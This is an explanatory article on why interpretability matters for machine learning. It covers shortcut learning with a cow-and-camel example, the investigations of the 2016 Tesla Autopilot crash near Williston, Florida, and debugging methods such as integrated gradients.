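# Why interpretability matters for machine learning: debugging, finding failures, trust, and the 2016 Tesla crash

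## What interpretability is and why test scores are not enough

Interpretability, or explainability, is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Most of the work concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) that training adjusts rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Banks, hospitals and carmakers use such models for credit scoring, diagnosis and driving. Developers judge them mainly by how often they answer correctly on a test, and much of the case for interpretability is that such a test can miss problems.

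### How developers train and test a network

A network that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it. The last layer produces two numbers, one for "cow" and one for "camel", and the label with the larger number is the network's answer.

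The weights start out random, so the first answers are guesses. During training, a program feeds in photographs with the right answers attached and computes a loss, a single number that rises as the answers get worse. The program then uses calculus to find, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats with the next batch of photographs, without anyone writing down what a cow looks like.

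Developers hold back some photographs to check whether the trained network works on new ones. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that they usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set. The share of correct answers on the test set is the test accuracy. This check can expose a network that has merely memorised its training photographs, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern in the whole collection, because a random split puts the same pattern into both sets.

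Reading the weights does not settle the matter either. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain why by comparing three kinds of system. A simplified aircraft autopilot follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", and an engineer can look back and see which rule fired. A linear model that predicts salary has the form

salary = a × age + b × years of schooling + c,

where training sets a, b and c. Each of the first two numbers belongs to one thing in the world, so a person can see what the model does with a person's age. In a deep network, one with many layers, a weight in the middle multiplies an activation that already depends on thousands of other weights, and it has no such meaning by itself. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes ordinary networks in which each neuron connects to thousands of others.

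For this reason Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right name. Anyone with access to the model can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes much the same difficulty, that researchers know the arithmetic exactly but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

### Ways of explaining a model

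One way to avoid the problem is to use a model simple enough to read directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses several, including short decision trees, which apply a few yes-or-no tests in sequence, and scoring systems, which add up points. Lipton cautions that such models are readable only when they are small. A deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

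Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, without changing the network. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score for its answer. Rudner and Toner reproduce maps in which a network's answer "dog" depends on the dog and its answer "sailboat" depends partly on the sea. Each map applies to only one picture, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

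Other researchers look for internal features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* describes a method called dictionary learning, which researchers have used to find features for things like friendship, screwdrivers and Paris. In a common version, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. They then study these features instead of the original neurons.

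Some newer methods use a separate model to describe a network's activations in words. These descriptions are easy to read, but they may not be faithful to what the network computed. Lipton pointed out this risk in an early system of this kind, whose developers trained the explaining model to reproduce human players' explanations. That model could learn to sound like a good player without describing the decisions of the model it was meant to explain.

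Studying features and describing activations are white-box methods, which require access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning a language model writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects black-box methods to catch fewer problems as models improve, because newer models can solve more of a task without writing down the steps.

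### Are single neurons readable?

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved to studying learned features instead.

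Late in 2026 some researchers disputed that view, including people who had helped establish it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons can be understood after all. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that, in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata argues that much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron's original function extended to related inputs. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain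 "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result by another route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier work had mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. They also examined what the neuron then contributes to the output, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

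Before the autumn, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already supported this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Cammarata's colleagues followed with measurements on a newer Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. This task was fairly easy because the alternative was random text.

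How far this goes towards understanding a whole model is in dispute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. Following how a large model picks a single word therefore means reading far more neurons than in a small one, however clear each neuron is.

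The practical gains so far are moderate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The late-2026 work makes looking inside a network easier and more promising than it seemed a year earlier, but it doesn't settle when doing so is necessary.

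### What a score leaves out

Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and systems that people have studied and used for so long that they trust them despite their imperfections. Their examples include sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary.

In their account, the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the developers have not managed to write everything they care about into the training objective or the test. This differs from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and plan for it, but they cannot do this for a requirement that nobody has stated. A lender may want a fair model but have no formula for fairness. A clinical model may aim to lower cholesterol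 but ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. Engineers working on a complex machine cannot list every situation in which it might fail.

A test score measures only the requirements built into the test, so a model can score well and still violate a requirement that was left out. An explanation shows a person something of how the model works, and they can compare that with everything they know about the task, including what they never thought to write down. The argument for interpretability depends most on this comparison, which is also its least secure step. The comparison fails if the explanation misrepresents how the model works or if the person doesn't notice what is wrong.

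Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to the same gap, between performance on a test set and the real costs of using the model. The common measures need only two things, the model's predictions and the right answers. For a test of n examples,

accuracy = (number of predictions that match the right answer) / n.

Accuracy doesn't measure how a model arrives at its predictions. Two models that get the same number of answers right on a test receive the same score, even if they reach those answers in very different ways.

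But Lipton also complains that people want too many things from "interpretability" at once, and distinguishes five. Some want grounds for trusting a model. Some hope its associations will suggest causes, which scientists could then test by experiment. Some want to know whether it will transfer to conditions unlike those it was trained in. Some want it to give a human decision-maker more information than a bare answer. Others want to check that its decisions are fair and to let people contest them.

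One method is unlikely to meet all of these demands, and some of them turn out not to require interpretability once they are stated precisely. If trust means only confidence that a model is accurate, high enough measured accuracy is sufficient and interpretability adds nothing. If trust means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, and especially whether a person would have got them right. Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and show that the explanation achieves its stated purpose.

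### Cows, camels and grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) illustrates the gap with a simple thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the data but has no real connection to the task, is called a shortcut. Training readily produces this shortcut because, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes, background colour is very easy to use and relying on it barely increases the loss.

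For example, a test set might contain 500 images of cows and 500 of camels, with grass behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, and sand behind the rest. One model classifies by the animal and is right 95% of the time on any background. A second model classifies by the background alone, answering "cow" whenever there is grass. The table also includes a balanced test, with grass behind half of the cows and half of the camels.

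| Photographs | Number in ordinary test | Number in balanced test | Animal model right | Grass model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 250 | 95% | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 250 | 95% | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 250 | 95% | 100% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 250 | 95% | 0% |

On the ordinary test, the grass model gets 475 cows and 475 camels right, which is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The animal model also scores 95%, so nobody could tell the two apart from these scores. On the balanced test, the animal model still scores 95%, but the grass model gets 250 of each animal right and drops to 50%, no better than chance.

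The grass model can even outscore a model that recognizes the animals themselves. Its score always equals the share of animals that stand on their usual background, so if that share is 99%, it scores 99%. If the other model scores lower, a developer who picks the higher score will choose the model that uses only the background. Such figures are common in research on the problem. For example, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) sets up an artificial version with three datasets, in which the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time.

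One objection is that the test was simply bad, since a balanced test would expose the grass model without anyone looking inside it. Lipton partly agrees and expects better performance measures to close the gap for some problems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) also provides evidence for the objection. It describes stress tests, which are extra trials aimed at particular practical demands, on models that performed equally well on ordinary test data. The models performed differently on the stress tests, even when they differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, so their outputs alone were enough to reveal the differences.

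Developers can balance a test set for grass only if they suspect that the model relies on it. Photographs also differ in light, season, camera, distance and many other ways, and just twenty yes-or-no properties make more than a million combinations. An explanation can show developers what to test. A developer who had never considered grass may see a saliency map highlight the pasture instead of the cow, and can then build the balanced test to check. The textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* gives a similar example from driving, a field in which people often cite the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. If an explanation shows that a cyclist detector depends mainly on the two wheels, engineers will think of testing it on bicycles whose side bags partly cover the wheels.

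This reply is good, but interpretability is not the only way to find the problem. Every one of the grass model's 50 mistakes is a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and a developer who compared those photographs would probably see the pattern. (Only two or three of the animal model's 50 mistakes would be of that sort.) This works only if the test set contains such exceptions. If every cow stands on grass and no camel does, the grass model makes no mistakes. Photographs from somewhere new may help, but only if the backgrounds there are really different. On the three artificial data sets above, a model that used only the background would score about 95%, 97% and 99%, and would seem better each time. Explanations are worth the effort in cases like these, where developers can't find the problem from the errors or the new data.

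Doshi-Velez and Kim propose judging an explanation by what it helps people do, and people mainly want explanations for four purposes. The first is debugging, when a developer has seen a wrong output and wants to find its cause. The second is finding failures before release, when nobody has seen anything go wrong and the model may look as good as the grass model did. The third is justifying trust, since an explanation may give a doctor or a regulator grounds to rely on an output or reject it. The fourth is scientific knowledge, which scientists hope to gain when a model has found a real pattern that people had missed.

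## The 2016 Tesla crash and what the car detected

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The car passed underneath, losing its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a group of driver-assistance systems that keep a car in its lane and at a chosen speed. Within weeks, journalists were linking the crash to neural networks and to the difficulty of explaining their mistakes. Readers can check that link against the official investigations, which describe what the sensors could detect, what had to happen before the car would brake, and which data survived.

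The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, published two documents. *ODI Resume* (2017) gives the results of the agency's search for a defect in the car, and *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) reconstructs the crash.

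### The last two minutes

Brown had left Cedar Key, on Florida's west coast, 41 minutes before the crash, and Autopilot was active for 37 of those minutes. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held the speed the driver set and slowed the car behind slower traffic, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. This is Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation, meaning the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

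The car checked for the driver's hands by measuring the small turning force they put on the steering wheel. The NTSB found that it detected hands for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes, and NHTSA later counted 26. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. After each chime it detected Brown's hands for one to three seconds, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a summary of the NTSB's technical findings. None of these warnings came in the last six minutes. At highway speed, the software could wait as long as five minutes before giving a first warning.

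The highway is straight near Williston, with two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but side roads cross it. The truck approached from the opposite direction, moved into the left-turn lane and crossed the median towards a local road. The table combines the two agencies' reconstructions.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.2 minutes | Brown switches Autosteer on for the last time |
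| 2 min 8 s | The car detects a vehicle ahead, which is pulling away |
| 1 min 51 s | Brown raises the set speed to 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone; this is his last recorded action |
| 1 min 35 s | From here on, the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| 10.4 s | Earliest point at which the two drivers could have seen each other |
| 9.7 s | The car starts down a gentle slope towards the junction |
| About 7 s | Brown has a clear view of the whole truck and the junction; the truck probably starts across the eastbound lanes |
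| 0 | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph, with no warning, braking or steering |

The NTSB's figure of 10.4 seconds is an upper limit. A low crest in the road gave the drivers a line of sight of 1,132 feet, and a car at 74 mph covers about 108.5 feet per second, so

1,132 ÷ 108.5 ≈ 10.4 seconds.

The truck was probably not in the car's path for the first few of those seconds. NHTSA's investigator returned to the site with a similar car and a large truck, and estimated that Brown had a clear view of the whole scene for about seven seconds. The investigator also estimated that the truck would have needed 6.3 to 7.3 seconds to reach the point of impact from a standstill. The truck driver said he had started from a standstill, though his accounts varied. He first told the investigator that he had not seen the Tesla, and later that he had seen it come over the crest and thought he had time to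 cross.

Even so, seven seconds was long enough to stop. The hardest that Tesla's cruise control could brake was half the acceleration of gravity, or about 16.1 feet per second squared. From 74 mph, the stopping distance at that rate is

v² ÷ 2a = 108.5² ÷ (2 × 16.1) ≈ 366 feet,

which the car covered in 3.4 seconds at full speed. A driver or a braking system that reacted three seconds after the truck began to cross could still have prevented the collision. Neither did, and the investigators never learned what Brown was doing. NHTSA found a laptop and an adjustable laptop mount in the car but no portable DVD player, contrary to news reports, and could not determine whether he had been watching a video.

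### From the sensors to the brakes

Besides Autopilot, the car had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it predicts a collision, and both were switched on. Electronic Design reports that they used a single one-megapixel black-and-white camera near the rear-view mirror and a radar behind the front grille with a range of up to 525 feet. Twelve ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers mainly tracked slow-moving objects close to the car, so they were of little use for detecting a truck hundreds of feet ahead.

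The camera sent its images to the EyeQ3, a chip made by the Israeli company Mobileye. Software on the chip searched each image for objects, classified them and combined the results with the radar's. NHTSA writes that the chip relied on "a large dataset of the rear images of vehicles" to classify objects, and that a complex or unusual shape could delay or prevent classification. A footnote adds that the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset. NHTSA does not explain how the chip used the images, but the usual method would be to train a classifier on them, as with the photographs of cows and camels. A classifier trained on the backs of vehicles would have been unlikely to recognise a long, blank rectangle raised about three feet off the road.

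The radar had a different weakness. It measured distance by timing how long a pulse took to return and, according to NHTSA, was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A truck crossing at nearly a right angle has almost no speed along the road, like a bridge or an overhead sign, which a car must ignore to avoid braking at every overpass.

Emergency braking required both sensors to agree, which guards against false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, and that their errors are independent. If either sensor alone could apply the brakes, the car would brake for 99.75% of obstacles but also in about 2% of harmless scenes. If both had to agree, it would brake in only 0.01% of harmless scenes but for only about 90% of obstacles. That trade-off may be sensible on a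 highway, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. But the system can detect each kind of obstacle no better than the weaker sensor does, and both sensors had difficulty detecting a crossing trailer.

With cruise control on, the NTSB explains, the system could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too, so the trailer did not have to look like the back of a car. Why the system did not brake for the trailer this way is the least certain part of the story. Tesla told US Senate staff in July 2016 that it was considering two theories, according to Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). Either both the camera and the radar had missed the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the signal had been discarded by the software, which engineers had designed to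 "tune out" structures such as bridges.

The agencies could establish that the failure was typical without settling this question. NHTSA tested another 2015 Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided most collisions with a vehicle that was stopped, slower or braking ahead of them, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed their path or turned left in front of them. The agency then asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers about their emergency braking systems, and none said that its systems up to the 2016 model year were meant to handle crossing traffic.

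Regulators had known of the limitation for years. An industry project sponsored by NHTSA tested automatic braking in crossing-path collisions and reported in 2011 that the systems recognised the target "very late or not at all". The report explained that a crossing vehicle is in the sensors' view only briefly before impact, and that a system sensitive enough to catch it would brake unnecessarily more often. The engineers found the limitation by driving cars at targets, without examining the software's internal computations.

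### The white trailer

On 30 June 2016, the day the crash became widely known, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". It added that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reproduces the statement. Business Insider's *The first self-driving car death may have just happened* quotes a further passage, in which Tesla pointed to the trailer's height and called the circumstances of the impact extremely rare.

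The weather gives this account only limited support. The sky was clear and the road dry. The sun was high and behind the Tesla, so it lit the side of the trailer and did not shine into the camera or Brown's eyes. A motorist who had been following the truck told the NTSB that nothing had blocked the two drivers' view of each other and that sun glare was not a problem.

This testimony is evidence against glare, but Tesla's explanation was that the white trailer looked too much like the bright sky. A pale trailer in full sunlight could have had little contrast with the sky behind it. The witness saw the truck from the other side, and a one-megapixel black-and-white camera might not pick out a truck that a person can see. Low contrast may therefore explain why the camera missed the trailer, but it is less likely to explain why Brown did nothing when he had a clear view for seven seconds.

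The NTSB gave a broader explanation, concluding that the car's automated control system "was not designed to, and did not," identify the crossing truck or recognise the coming collision. This explanation doesn't depend on the trailer's colour, since a dark trailer on an overcast day could have produced the same result. Mobileye had made a similar point as soon as the crash became public. In a statement published by Electrek, it said that then-current emergency braking was for rear-end collisions, and that from 2018 its own systems would detect vehicles turning across a car's path.

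In its public reply, Tesla blamed the combination of the trailer's high white side and a radar signature much like that of an overhead sign. Tesla thus attributed the failure to the particular circumstances of one truck, while Mobileye attributed it to the limits of a whole generation of technology. Both companies had a reputation to protect. Mobileye announced in July that it would stop supplying Tesla, and its co-founder Amnon Shashua accused the carmaker of "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", Fortune (2016) reported, while Tesla said that Mobileye could not keep up with its product changes. NHTSA's track tests and its survey of manufacturers favour Mobileye's explanation but do not rule out Tesla's, since a system that was generally poor at detecting crossing vehicles may have had extra trouble with a white one.

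Tesla's position also changed depending on its audience. After the Senate briefing, the company said that it had not suggested that either the cameras or the radar "caused" the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016). That fits the view that braking for the truck was the driver's job, but it differs greatly from the simple explanation that the camera could not tell a trailer from the sky.

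### What the car recorded

The best way to test the white-trailer explanation would be to look at the camera's images, but the way the car stored its data makes that impossible. While the car was on, a central computer wrote the car's speed, steering angle, pedal positions, Autopilot status and distance to any vehicle ahead to a removable memory card. It recorded some of these values once a second and others only when they changed.

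The car, however, saved camera images only when it issued a collision warning or began emergency braking, according to Electronic Design. It then kept eight frames, taken one second apart around that moment, and a snapshot of the radar, the camera and the system's internal state. Neither a warning nor braking occurred before this crash, so nothing triggered the car to save the frames or the snapshot. The eight images that investigators recovered from the card came from an earlier, unrelated event. This design left almost no detailed evidence about dangers that the system had missed.

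The remaining data was a log of 53 variables and 42 kinds of error message, covering 42 hours. It showed the car's speed, the settings Brown had chosen and the absence of any braking. It contained no sign that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. But the log might have looked the same if the radar had picked up the trailer and the software had discarded the signal. The agencies' reports include no raw radar data and no intermediate results from the camera chip, so a reader can't use them to decide between Tesla's two theories.

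Investigators also depended on Tesla to read the log. US law does not require cars to have an event data recorder, the equivalent of a flight recorder, but manufacturers that install one must follow a federal standard and make a tool for reading it commercially available. The Model S had no such recorder, and only Tesla's own software could convert most of its files into ordinary units. A Tesla representative had removed the memory card from the wreck before NHTSA's crash investigators heard of the accident, and the agency worked from a translated copy. The NTSB selected the variables it considered relevant from the hundreds the car could record, and Tesla converted them.

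Nothing indicates that Tesla altered the data, and the data fit the physical evidence. NHTSA's investigator used the recorded speeds to calculate how far the car travelled between the trailer and a utility pole it hit nine seconds later, and the result matched the distance measured at the site. Still, the NTSB concluded that outsiders could not analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. It asked the US Department of Transportation to define a standard set of data for automated vehicles.

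Under the standard the board had in mind, recorders would log whether the driver or the automation was in control, and how often and for how long each acted. That would help settle who was driving but not explain why a camera had missed a trailer. A more ambitious NHTSA policy of September 2016 called for recorders that would help investigators understand how an automated vehicle had "sensed and responded to its driving environment". Some later Teslas kept more data, and after another collision with a crossing semitrailer, the company gave the NTSB video of about the last six seconds.

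### No defect, but a flawed design

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 after finding no defect in the design or performance of emergency braking or Autopilot, and no incident in which either had failed to work as designed. Based on the track tests, the agency reasoned that emergency braking was meant for rear-end collisions, that Tesla's system was as good as its competitors', and that it could not be expected to handle a crossing truck. The agency added that closing the case did not mean it had found that no safety defect existed.

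NHTSA also calculated that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer in its cars. The figure covers all the miles the cars drove before and after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars were while Autopilot was steering.

The NTSB published its conclusions that September. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Florida police had already cited the truck driver. Tests found traces of marijuana in his blood, but the board could not determine whether it had impaired him.

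One criticism was that the car allowed Autosteer on a road it was not meant for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, meaning roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, where no truck can turn across the lanes. The roads and circumstances in which an automated system is meant to be used are called its operational design domain. Highway 27A was outside Autosteer's domain because it has junctions and private driveways. The car had the map data to recognise this, but its software classed the highway as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build the limits into the system instead of relying on drivers to follow them.

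The board also objected to how the car monitored the driver. Driving depends mainly on sight, and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a person is looking. The NTSB called steering-wheel force a poor substitute for measuring attention and concluded that Tesla's use of it had not been effective. NHTSA had been more lenient. It found that Tesla's engineers had considered in advance that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and judged that their precautions appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk.

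The two agencies agreed on most of the facts and differed largely because they applied different tests. A regulator looking for a defect compares a product with its specification and with similar products. By that standard, a car that does not respond to crossing trucks can be working properly. The NTSB was free to criticise the specification itself. In a separate statement, NTSB member Christopher Hart described the crash as an example of automation introduced "because we can", without enough thought for the people who would use it. He doubted that many owners read the manual, and thought the name "Autopilot" might make the public think the car needed no supervision.

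In September 2016, before either agency had reported, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and disabled Autosteer for a period after three warnings. A year later, the NTSB noted that drivers could still turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

### How the crash became an argument about neural networks

The journalists who covered the crash in the summer of 2016 had none of this information. They had Tesla's statement, and many retold it as a failure of machine vision. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), published the day after the statement, reported that the car's camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. Tesla had written only that "Autopilot" had not noticed the trailer, which could equally mean a failure of the radar or of the rule for combining the two sensors. WRAL TechWire gave the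 same account and attributed it to both the government and Tesla, although NHTSA had only just begun its investigation.

In Scientific American's *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Ragunathan Rajkumar said Tesla's description suggested that computer vision was probably the main problem. He added that high reliability was possible only by combining two or more sensors. The Model S combined two, but because both had to agree before the car would brake, the radar could cancel a correct detection by the camera and could not make up for a missed one. The article also reported Mobileye's statement that its braking systems were not designed for crossing vehicles, an explanation investigators later adopted.

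MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* explicitly connects the Florida crash with the difficulty of taking a neural network apart to find out how it reaches a decision. According to the article, Tesla had not disclosed exactly how Autopilot worked, but Mobileye offered software that used deep networks to recognise vehicles and road signs. If such a network misidentifies an object in a photograph, it may be hard, "though not impossible", to tell which feature of the image caused the error.

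Each of these statements was reasonable, but together they suggest more than the article had evidence for. The article did not establish that a neural network had failed in Florida, and neither agency later said what kind of algorithm the EyeQ3 used to classify vehicles. The article's sharpest quotation was about end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Karl Iagnemma, the founder of a company developing driverless taxis, called the output of such a system "a fairly inscrutable function". The Model S instead divided the work between separate sensors, software that classified objects, and a rule for when to brake that NHTSA could state in one sentence.

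The headline's prediction came partly true, but for a more ordinary reason than the article gave. Investigators could explain from the car's design why it had not braked. Its makers had built the emergency braking for rear-end collisions, and it did not work for crossing traffic. But investigators could not find out what the camera's software had computed as the trailer came into view, because any interpretability method would have required the images, and the car had not kept them.

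## Debugging: tracing a known error to its cause

Debugging starts from an error that someone has already seen. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a computer to steer a Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while a neural network learned to match his steering to the images from a camera, and then he let the network drive. This worked well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. The network had been using roadside grass to judge the road's direction, so it steered wrongly when a bridge came into view.

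The network was tiny by today's standards. One version that Pomerleau described had 960 inputs, one for each point of a coarse camera image, and 30 outputs for steering directions. Between them were five neurons, called hidden units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has

960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights.

Even in a network that small, the cause was not obvious from the weights. But in his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau insisted that neural networks "are not just black boxes" and analysed what individual hidden units did. One typical unit responded to a road-shaped region on the left of the image by pushing the output towards a sharp left turn, which would bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road. Networks he trained on highways had units that detected lane markings instead. Each network had learned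 whatever features of its training images correlated with correct steering, and on some roads those included grass.

### From a wrong output to a repair

Debugging a network takes roughly six steps. For the Humvee they would look like this:

1. Reproduce the error, by feeding the network recorded images of the bridge and checking that it still steers to one side.
2. Locate the part of the input or the network that is responsible, for example by covering different parts of the image.
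3. Form a hypothesis, such as that the network follows the edge of the grass.
4. Test the hypothesis by changing only that part. An engineer could paint grass along the bridge, or remove it from an ordinary road.
5. Repair the network, perhaps by training it on more roads without grass.
6. Retest it on the bridge, and also on ordinary roads, because a repair can break something else.

Interpretability mainly helps locate the cause and form a hypothesis. The other steps are ordinary experiments, which are easy to skip once an explanation sounds convincing. Scientific American's account of the Humvee gives the diagnosis but doesn't mention a repair. Pomerleau did find a general remedy for gaps in the training data. He added artificial images of rare situations to the camera images, and he considered this crucial for reliable driving.

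### Scoring the parts of an input

Attribution methods are the best-known tools for locating a cause. Suppose a program rates X-rays with the formula

score = 2 × (medical evidence) + 3 × (hospital tag) − 1

and reports disease whenever the score is above zero. The medical evidence is a number from 0 to 1. The hospital tag is 1 if the image carries the printed mark of a hospital with many seriously ill patients, and 0 if it doesn't. For a patient with weak evidence of 0.2 and a tag, the score is

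2 × 0.2 + 3 × 1 − 1 = 2.4,

so the program reports disease. The evidence contributed 0.4 and the tag contributed 3. Without the tag, the score would be 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which reverses the decision. Without the medical evidence, it would still be 2, so this patient's diagnosis depends on the tag alone.

A deep network has no short formula that shows each input's contribution. The simplest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the X-ray formula, the gradients are 2 and 3 for every patient, including patients whose images have no tag. Gradients measure the effect of a small change in an input, which can differ from what that input contributed.

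The difference matters most when a score has levelled off. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1, much as a network's confidence may stop rising once it has enough evidence. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if x had no influence, yet f would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. A method called integrated gradients avoids this mistake by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral starting point, or baseline, to the actual input. For one input x and a baseline b, the formula that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give for the method becomes

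attribution = (x − b) × ∫₀¹ f′(b + α(x − b)) dα,

where f′ is the gradient and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With b = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is

2 × ½ = 1.

This equals f(2) − f(0). A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points on the path. For example, the gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average ½. With many inputs, the attributions add up to the score for the actual input minus the score for the baseline.

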